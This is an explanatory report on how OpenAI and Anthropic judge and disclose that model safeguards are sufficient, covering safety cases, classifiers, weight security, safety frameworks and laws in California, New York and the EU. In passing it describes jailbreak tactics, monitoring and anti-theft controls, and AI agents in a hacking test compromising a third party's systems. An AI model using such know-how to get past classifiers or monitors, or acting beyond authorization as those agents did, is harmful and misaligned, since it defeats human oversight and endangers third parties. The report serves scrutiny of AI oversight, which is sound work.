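# How frontier AI developers report that their safeguards are sufficient, and what outsiders can confirm

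## What does it mean to say a model's safeguards are sufficient?

Before an AI company releases a model that might help someone cause severe harm, it has to decide whether the model's protections reduce the danger enough. These protections, called safeguards, include trained refusals, filters, account bans and locked servers. A sufficiency determination is the company's formal finding that the safeguards are good enough for a given release. For example, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's September 1 announcement, states that the safeguards on the company's new model, Astra, "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

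Calling safeguards sufficient is partly a forecast and partly a value judgment. OpenAI had test results and a view of how attackers behave, but it still had to predict whether anyone would get past the safeguards. By saying "sufficiently", it acknowledged that some risk remained and judged that risk acceptable. The company's own rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the same rules, an internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The finding applies only to the release under review, which in Astra's case was a widely available model whose most advanced hacking abilities would go at first to a small group of testers.

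### Two ways to argue that a model is safe to release

A developer can argue that its model lacks the dangerous ability, or it can accept that the model may have the ability and argue that the safeguards will hold. Engineers call a worked-out argument of either kind a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

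*Safety Cases* (2024) describes the usual argument from inability. A red team, which plays the attacker on the developer's behalf, works out how someone could cause a catastrophe with an unrestricted copy of the model. The team then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to complete to be of any use in those plans. If the model fails them even after extra training meant to draw the skill out, the developer concludes that it could not do the real tasks either. That conclusion can be wrong if the red team overlooks a way to cause a catastrophe or if the extra training fails to draw out a skill the model has.

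An argument from safeguards needs different evidence from an argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model's score on virology questions doesn't show whether a filter works. It is also more fragile. An attacker who defeats every filter gains nothing if the model cannot help build a weapon, but if it can, a single reliable way around the filters may give the attacker full access to that ability.

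*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start with inability arguments and have to give them up as their models improved. For biology, this took less than a year. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had been the reason for confidence in their safety, though it expected that to end soon. In May, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out computer tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds a third case from the same year, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which triggered the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk.

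OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and Anthropic likewise said only that it could not rule this out for its own model. But it had also become harder to argue that models lacked this capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, while laws and treaties keep researchers from testing directly whether a model helps someone make a weapon. A high score on a proxy does not prove that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, but it removes the main reason for ruling that out.

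For cyberattack, the change came in 2026. OpenAI had judged that its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of its threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The next model, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), was the first to pass all three of the company's tests: competition-style hacking puzzles, a set of flaws in real web applications, and simulated networks that the model must break into from start to finish. Its score on the web applications was only slightly higher, at 90% compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI noted that passing all three tests does not prove a model has the ability, since the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice an intruder. It applied the stronger safeguards anyway, again because it could not rule the ability out.

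Anthropic went further in April, when it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for general release and gave it only to partners doing defensive security work. In June it released a new model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and a few trusted partners were offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind. Sufficiency also has to be judged for each release rather than for the model, since Anthropic needed one argument for giving the public the model with safeguards and another for giving trusted partners the model without them.

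By then, developers' claims about their models' abilities had also become firmer. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model's abilities could "be misused to cause serious damage," as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of hacking ability. By September 1, it believed that Astra had. In 2025, by contrast, the safeguards were a precaution against an ability that might not have existed, so a failure might have done no harm.

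### The parts of a safeguards argument

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice, someone with a basic technical background, meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. Astra is Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal.

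Thresholds depend on threat models, which describe who might do the harm and how. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a threat model in which the attacker is a lone novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A state laboratory would pose a very different threat to the same safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI considered both malicious users and the model itself taking harmful actions that nobody had authorized. OpenAI had reason to consider the second threat because, earlier in the summer, AI agents running a hacking test had compromised a third party's systems in what it calls the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

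Malicious users usually rely on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have got past safeguards simply by saying that they needed the information for legitimate research, or by using alternative terms. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question in a field. Someone trying to build a weapon needs a long series of answers, and finding a new jailbreak for each one would take far longer.

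Besides training the model to refuse, the main defense against jailbreaks is the classifier, a separate automated system that monitors conversations and can block them. Anthropic trained the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 on artificial examples of harmful and harmless questions and answers about weapons. They check what users send and what the model writes back in real time, and intervene when either appears to belong to a narrow class of dangerous material.

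Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4 do not aim to stop a user from learning the chemical formula for sarin, a nerve agent, or to defeat a jailbreak that works on only a few questions. The company accepts these limits because its threat model concerns extended help throughout a weapons project. It also expected people to find new jailbreaks after release, so the residual risk includes misuse between the discovery of a jailbreak and its fix.

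### Why a claim has to cover theft as well as misuse

Refusals, classifiers and account bans are deployment safeguards, which limit what people can do with the developer's product. Classifiers and bans work only while the model runs on machines the developer controls. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, can run it elsewhere without either safeguard. Trained refusals are copied along with the weights, but a thief can remove them by further training, as people already do with models whose weights are public.

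Security safeguards exist to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls around Claude Opus 4, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are so large, Anthropic hopes this limit would slow copying enough for its staff to notice and stop it, even if an intruder had otherwise taken over much of the system. In 2025 these limits were still preliminary.

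Safeguards against misuse and safeguards against model theft fail in different ways. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can patch the classifier, ban the account or withdraw the product, but can't recall stolen weights. Even perfect security against theft doesn't prevent people from misusing a public product. A finding that severe harm is unlikely therefore needs to cover both misuse and theft, and readers should check which of these a document addresses. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explicitly excludes protection against model theft, so a developer could follow it fully and still report nothing about theft.

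Security safeguards also keep a model away from systems it should not reach. This matters before release too, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of Astra, isolated the model more strictly, monitored its internal work and kept staff on call who could stop it.

### Where developers report the finding

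Most readers see these claims in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, risks and protections. OpenAI published Astra's on September 3, two days after announcing its finding, and revised or extended it on three dates before the end of the month. The card covers much more than safeguards against severe harm, including how the model treats teenagers, and this breadth makes its numbers easy to misread. For instance, the chapter on jailbreaks reports tests of the model without the classifiers used alongside it in the real product. OpenAI states this clearly, so the scores should be read as measuring one layer of protection.

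OpenAI's framework calls for the fuller argument to be made in a safeguards report, which lists the ways a release could cause severe harm, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work, and assesses the residual risk. This internal report goes to the Safety Advisory Group along with a separate report on the model's capabilities. The public sees only what OpenAI chooses to include in the system card. The company promises to publish information about safeguards for models past the High threshold but keeps the right to summarize or redact it.

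Some safeguards reports are public. Anthropic released a detailed one on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and the AI Security Institute recommends that developers publish their justifications, redacted if necessary. A risk report is broader and periodically assesses the overall risk from a company's models with their safeguards in place. But a document with "risk report" in its name can have a narrower scope. Anthropic issued an "alignment risk report" alongside the system card for Mythos Preview, and a blog post by the vendor WaveSpeed describes the report as covering deception and other misbehavior by the model.

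### Sufficient against whom, and for what?

In its announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but whether the safeguards are sufficient depends heavily on the attacker. This refusal rate might be enough against a person who tries once and gives up. An attacker who made 20 attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would get through at least once about 83% of the time. This calculation does not estimate the actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and Astra has classifiers behind its refusals.

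For this reason the AI Security Institute wants developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, whom they must stop and what assumptions they rely on before gathering evidence. Clymer and colleagues offer a template for such a claim, which says that the assistant does not raise the risk of a given class of harm, through a given route, above a given threshold. To test the claim, they suggest that experts could write a set of harmful requests typical of the route and red-teamers could try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer would record how long each success takes and compare those times with estimates of how long real attackers would persist.

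Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project takes two years without the assistant and that one would-be attacker would persist that long. With an unguarded assistant, it takes six months and 30 people would persist. Safeguards add four months of searching for jailbreaks, and only six people would last the full ten months. If everyone who persists succeeds, the unguarded assistant adds 29 successes and the guarded one adds five. The safeguards remove most of the added danger, but nobody can call them sufficient without first deciding whether five more successes are tolerable, which they might be for minor fraud but would not be for a pandemic.

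The method has weak points. Clymer and colleagues say it assumes that the red-teamers are at least as able and motivated as the attackers they stand in for, and that the safeguards tested are no stronger than those in the product. Its estimates of persistence also come partly from surveys of experts. Clymer and colleagues present the method as one of several options and grant that some cases don't need its calculation, such as when breaking the safeguards plainly takes more time than the model's help would save.

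In its statement about Astra, OpenAI defined severe harm and specified what the safeguards must stop people from doing: developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or attacking hardened targets from start to finish. But it described the attackers only as malicious actors and gave no figure for how much risk it would tolerate. Critics had anticipated this lack of detail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complained that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice," and *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of the 2025 release of that name, called a claim to meet OpenAI's security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside." The framework does tell staff to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so OpenAI may have firmer numbers internally, and publishing some of them could help an attacker. Without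 those numbers, an outsider can check whether OpenAI followed its procedure but can't tell whether Astra's safeguards met the company's standard.

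## What do the companies' safety frameworks require them to show?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contain the most detailed published rules for deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Both companies first issued these documents in 2023 and have since rewritten them. The rules describe in some detail what evidence staff must gather and who reviews it, but they rarely state how good the results have to be.

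### OpenAI's first method: test the protected model again

The earliest version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a pass mark. Staff would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act on its own. They would run the same tests on two versions of the model, one without protections that they had tuned to bring out the dangerous skill, and one with protections. OpenAI could release the model only if the protected version's score, called the post-mitigation score, was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

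In the document's hypothetical example scorecard, a model without mitigations can, with help, complete some freelance jobs on Fiverr. With mitigations it completes none, and its autonomy rating falls from medium to low.

OpenAI dropped this method in April 2025. In the change log of its new framework, it called rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and said it would assess each safeguard more thoroughly instead. It didn't explain the flaw there, but a hypothetical example shows it. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of dangerous questions correctly, and OpenAI then trains it to refuse 95% of them. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, but its score drops to about 4%, as if it had almost none. An attacker who finds a wording that the model doesn't refuse can get correct answers 80% of the time again.

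The old method also missed safeguards outside the model. OpenAI had suggested that releasing a model only to trusted parties could count as a mitigation, but neither restricting access nor banning accounts changes a model's test answers. OpenAI did plan to look for the worst known case even after adding mitigations, so its testers could have tried jailbreaks. The result would still have been a single rating, with no indication of which safeguard was working or how long an attacker would need to get past it.

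The change improved the method but removed OpenAI's simple pass mark. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version for clearer thinking about how tests and protections fit together. It also concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it states no level of assurance for safeguards.

### OpenAI's procedure since April 2025

In its announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Most of these turned out to be steps staff must follow.

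OpenAI's staff begin by listing the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm. For a model that is good at hacking, one route might be a criminal group using it to automate attacks, and another might be the model carrying out an attack that nobody asked for. For each route, staff identify safeguards that already exist or that OpenAI needs to build. They then choose a measure of how well each safeguard works and a threshold it must meet. For a classifier, the measure might be the share of harmful requests it catches, and the threshold might be 95%, though that figure is only an illustration because the framework gives none. Staff set the thresholds case by case, and OpenAI does not have to publish them.

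The Safeguards Report contains the matched list of routes and safeguards, the evidence on how well the safeguards work, an assessment of the residual risk, and any notable limitations of the information.

The framework requires a new report only when a release might reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing report doesn't cover, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. Reusing reports avoids unnecessary work on small updates, but the evidence for a model's safeguards may be older than the model. A significant change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers train it further, can mean that an old report no longer applies.

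The Safety Advisory Group then weighs the report alongside the model's capabilities, the threat model and the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it is confident in the safeguards, it can recommend release. It can also ask for more evidence that they work. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release, perhaps to fewer people. The framework sets no minimum score for any of these decisions, and it encourages the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

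The group's recommendation is not binding. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk and act without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. In practice, "sufficient" means that the chief executive or designee found the remaining risk acceptable and the board did not reverse the decision.

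### Three claims against misuse

OpenAI's framework requires the company to address every plausible known route to misuse with at least one of three claims. It gives examples of safeguards and evidence for each claim, but OpenAI may use others.

| Claim | What OpenAI has to show | Evidence it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users cannot get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks | How often red teams succeed with given resources; how common jailbreaks were in past releases; results of jailbreak bounties and benchmarks |
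| Usage monitoring | Staff and automated systems stop misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale | How much misuse the monitors catch and how many alarms are false; response times; time taken to patch a known jailbreak; whether red teams can open many accounts unnoticed |
| Trust-based access | The people who get access will not use the model to cause severe harm | Gradual release to wider groups, with monitoring for abuse |

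One claim can be enough for a given route, so OpenAI could concede that people will jailbreak a model and still argue that its monitors will catch them. That argument works best when the attacker needs help over weeks or months, as in a weapons project. It is weaker when a single answer could do the damage, such as a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a power company's software, because the attacker may already have the code by the time someone reviews the alert.

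Trust-based access has the weakest evidence. OpenAI's suggested safeguards include identity checks and limits on what each customer can do, but the only way it suggests to assess them is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse. A careful attacker would behave well during that period. For robustness, by contrast, OpenAI suggests measuring how often red teams succeed relative to the resources they use, which gives some indication of the effort a real attacker would need.

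The claims also contain undefined terms. Monitors must act within an "acceptable time frame" and before harm reaches an "unacceptable scale," but OpenAI doesn't put a number on either, so it's unclear whether a team that takes two days to ban an account would meet these requirements.

A parallel set of claims covers cases where the model itself might cause the harm. OpenAI can argue that the model can't carry out long tasks alone, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems supervise it effectively, or that its environment gives it no way to do damage. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards of this kind even before large-scale use by its own staff. One suggested test of supervision has red-teamers act as a hostile AI agent while OpenAI checks that its monitors catch them at a high rate, though that rate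 is again unspecified.

### When a competitor's safeguards are weaker

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. People could then get dangerous help elsewhere, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm. OpenAI describes this in terms of marginal risk, the risk that its own release adds.

Before OpenAI adjusts its safeguards in response to a competitor's release, it must rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to back this up.

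The reasoning is sensible up to a point, since blocking an answer achieves little if a similar model will give it to anyone. But the same safeguards could go from insufficient to sufficient within a week because of something a competitor did. OpenAI says it wants to avoid a race to the bottom, yet a company could stay ahead of a competitor that has almost no safeguards by having only slightly better ones. The condition on overall risk is a stronger limit, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it. Outsiders could at least check whether OpenAI had made the required public acknowledgment. OpenAI doesn't have to make one when its Safety Advisory Group considers competitors' models in an ordinary release decision, which the group always does.

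### What OpenAI promises to publish

OpenAI says in the opening pages of its framework that the document explains how it will "show externally that the safeguards are sufficient," but its specific commitment is narrower. For major releases, OpenAI will publish the scope of its testing, its capability results in each tracked area, its reasoning for the release and any other decisive information. For models past the High threshold, it will also publish "information about safeguards," which it may redact or summarize.

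OpenAI does not promise to publish the Safeguards Report itself, the efficacy thresholds or the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Its employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. So an employee may learn that the group had doubts about a release even if the public does not.

OpenAI's commitment to outside checks has also weakened. In 2023, it wrote that qualified independent auditors would check its evaluations and the corresponding mitigations. Under its 2025 rules, outside experts test the safeguards if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available.

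### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its safeguards reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy. Version 2.2 of that policy, in effect from May 2025 to February 2026, required ASL-3 protections once a model reached certain capability thresholds. These protections consisted of a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft.

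To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The policy set seven criteria. Anthropic had to map the threats and the routes an attacker might take, build several layers of defense, and test them with red teams. It had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks before they added much to an attacker's abilities, and specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was still operating within the accepted risk. It also had to set criteria for giving trusted users a less restricted version, and document how the model would meet the standard on a partner's systems.

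The red-teaming criterion came closest to a pass mark. It required Anthropic to demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to be able to consistently get help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other tools they could use. The policy gave no figure for "highly unlikely," so applying the criterion still involved judgment. But it is easier to test than OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because it specifies the attacker, the kind of failure that matters and the baseline for comparison. If a red team with modest resources had found a universal jailbreak that gave it this kind of help, Anthropic would have had trouble claiming to meet the criterion.

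In October 2024, before any model needed these protections, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for the defensive layers. Under the plan, Anthropic would adjust access for different groups of users, filter conversations with classifiers in real time, and examine them more thoroughly afterward. In the later check, a small, cheap model could scan everything and pass suspicious cases to a stronger one. As the last layer, staff would respond rapidly to new jailbreaks by retraining and retesting the classifiers.

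Anthropic also narrowed the range of attackers that the security standard had to cover. On May 14, 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3, it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it let the company meet the standard without showing that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the model.

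Anthropic did set some precise requirements, which are useful to outsiders because the company can report specific breaches of them. Its original policy called for capability tests every three months, and in 2024 it disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late. It also disclosed that the tests in one field had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and relaxed the testing interval to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed work.

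### Risk reports replace the ASL-3 test

Anthropic replaced this system on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy, which it described as a comprehensive rewrite. The policy still includes capability thresholds, but the main public document has changed. It previously assessed whether one model's protections met a fixed standard. It is now a risk report that quantifies the risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models and describes what the company is doing about it. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of detailed goals.

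Anthropic had published a forerunner two weeks earlier, a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The old policy required a written case about the danger of a model pursuing its own goals once the model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was more subjective than it would like. It published the report anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

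An estimate of total risk can cover dangers that a model-by-model test might miss, such as several models that are each fairly safe but together pose a larger risk. But Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy mentions no maximum level of risk that a report must stay below. The roadmap is more definite because it sets goals that Anthropic can either meet or miss. In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two, one of which was to complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own statement that it met a goal like this one.

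Anthropic has amended the new policy four times, and several of the changes affect how much outsiders can rely on the reports. Since April 29, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. The trust also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Since July 8, Anthropic has had to mark where it removed material from the public version. This is an advantage over OpenAI's rule, which allows summaries, because readers can't see where a summary leaves something out.

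Other changes in July made the reports easier to produce. Anthropic may now assess the risk as of a date before publication, so its report of August 14 covers events only up to July 15. It must share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. It may also divide the unredacted report among several reviewers, as long as each part has at least one reviewer. That makes it easier to use specialists, but a reviewer who sees only the section on classifiers can't judge whether a weakness there undermines an argument elsewhere.

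### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

OpenAI is also replacing its rules. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities as signs of growing risk. In a passage quoted on the blog thezvi, the company wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also made new monitoring mandatory for training its most capable models, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The current framework's rules on monitoring include no target this precise.

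As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to its 2025 Preparedness Framework. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, is a companion document for legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

The delay matters because the 2025 framework has no finished rules for Critical models, the most dangerous category. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had one. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it tightened its security and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On September 1, it declared Astra Critical under the existing framework. It published the safeguard requirements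 for the model in the same announcement as its finding that the model met them, rather than in advance.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, is the clearest sign of what may come next. OpenAI argues that a company should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal would require companies to argue for safety during training, when a capable model might already do harm, as well as at release.

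According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines also require another team member to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Auditors get enough access to check the argument in the safety case. OpenAI also says it will publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents, which is a narrower promise than publishing the safety cases.

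The Safety Advisory Group's power under OpenAI's 2025 framework is much weaker than a veto. By November, OpenAI had adopted safety cases as part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

Dissent reports will work only if employees feel free to write them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

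*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as having to show that a system is "acceptably safe," so someone still has to decide what is acceptable. OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each new level of capability before going further. It suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell when a model has reached such a level (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The company wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor the model, but has not said what a developer would have to show to pass.

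## What does the law require developers to disclose, and to whom?

OpenAI and Anthropic first wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have one, and New York will too from January 2027. These governments make companies write their own rules, follow them and report on the results, but none has set a standard for how strong a model's safeguards must be. Much of the reporting goes to officials rather than to the public.

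### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the law counts only incidents in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A cyberattack in which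 a hacker closely directs the model at every step therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even though preventing such attacks is a main purpose of cyber safeguards.

A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company applies safeguards, how it reviews whether they are adequate before a release or extensive internal use, how it uses outsiders to test them, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law requires the company only to describe how it "approaches" these matters, so a company could presumably write that it brings in outside testers when it sees fit.

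With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the company took to follow its framework. Safeguards come under that last item. The company doesn't have to say how well each safeguard performed or why it judged them sufficient.

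A company does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. It sends summaries of its risk assessments for internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries and reports of serious incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish anonymized incident totals, so readers may learn the number of incidents but not which companies had them.

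Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments, so a company can leave out a great deal without redacting anything.

Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company can be penalized for missing or misleading disclosures, for failing to report an incident, or for failing to follow its own framework, including commitments it made voluntarily. The law excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

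### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law will be similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely following California's law, with additions on incident response, ownership disclosure, penalties and oversight. According to another firm, Davis Polk, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, file disclosures and report safety incidents. As in California, they may redact trade secrets and details that would compromise security.

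Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. The amendments also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold.

The biggest difference between New York's law and California's may be the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write and enforce rules. The department could ask for more detail about safeguards than California does, but its intentions won't be clear until it proposes rules.

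### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act applies to more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must meet the Act's requirements. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and following its safety and security chapter.

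A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. The report covers how the company assessed the model's risks, what safeguards it applied and why it accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI also documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. If the justification relies on classifiers, one such condition might be a new kind of jailbreak that they cannot detect. An outsider who knew these conditions would know what to watch for after a release.

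The public has no right to the report. The Code calls for a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and companies may leave out details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them.

California law guarantees the public a summary of a developer's argument that its safeguards are sufficient, but doesn't require the developer to show any official the full argument. In the EU, officials see the full argument, but the public may not get even a summary. The AI Office could therefore know that a classifier misses one in ten harmful requests, while the model's users know only that the classifier exists.

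EU fines can also be much larger. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

### How OpenAI fits one procedure to both laws

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its existing procedures meet California's and the EU's requirements. Under California law, this document is the framework that OpenAI must follow, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework.

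Much of the content comes from the Preparedness Framework. For hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI uses almost the same definitions of High and Critical but calls them Tier 2 and Tier 3. OpenAI also adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which California does not count as a catastrophic risk. It had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

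OpenAI equates the EU's Model Report with California's transparency report, and says it also publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards. It doesn't promise to publish the Model Report itself, so an OpenAI system card may not contain everything the AI Office received.

The two documents can also diverge over time. In the EU, OpenAI will update a Model Report if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident or a change in how people use the model. For its most capable models, it will consider an update every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month. OpenAI does not promise to tell the public when it revises a Model Report.

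OpenAI's rules on safeguards are less detailed than those in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits to "appropriate" measures and says it will not release a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't define those levels. The rules also omit the step in which staff set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. California's attorney general therefore has little to enforce, since it is hard to prove that a company failed to take "appropriate" measures.

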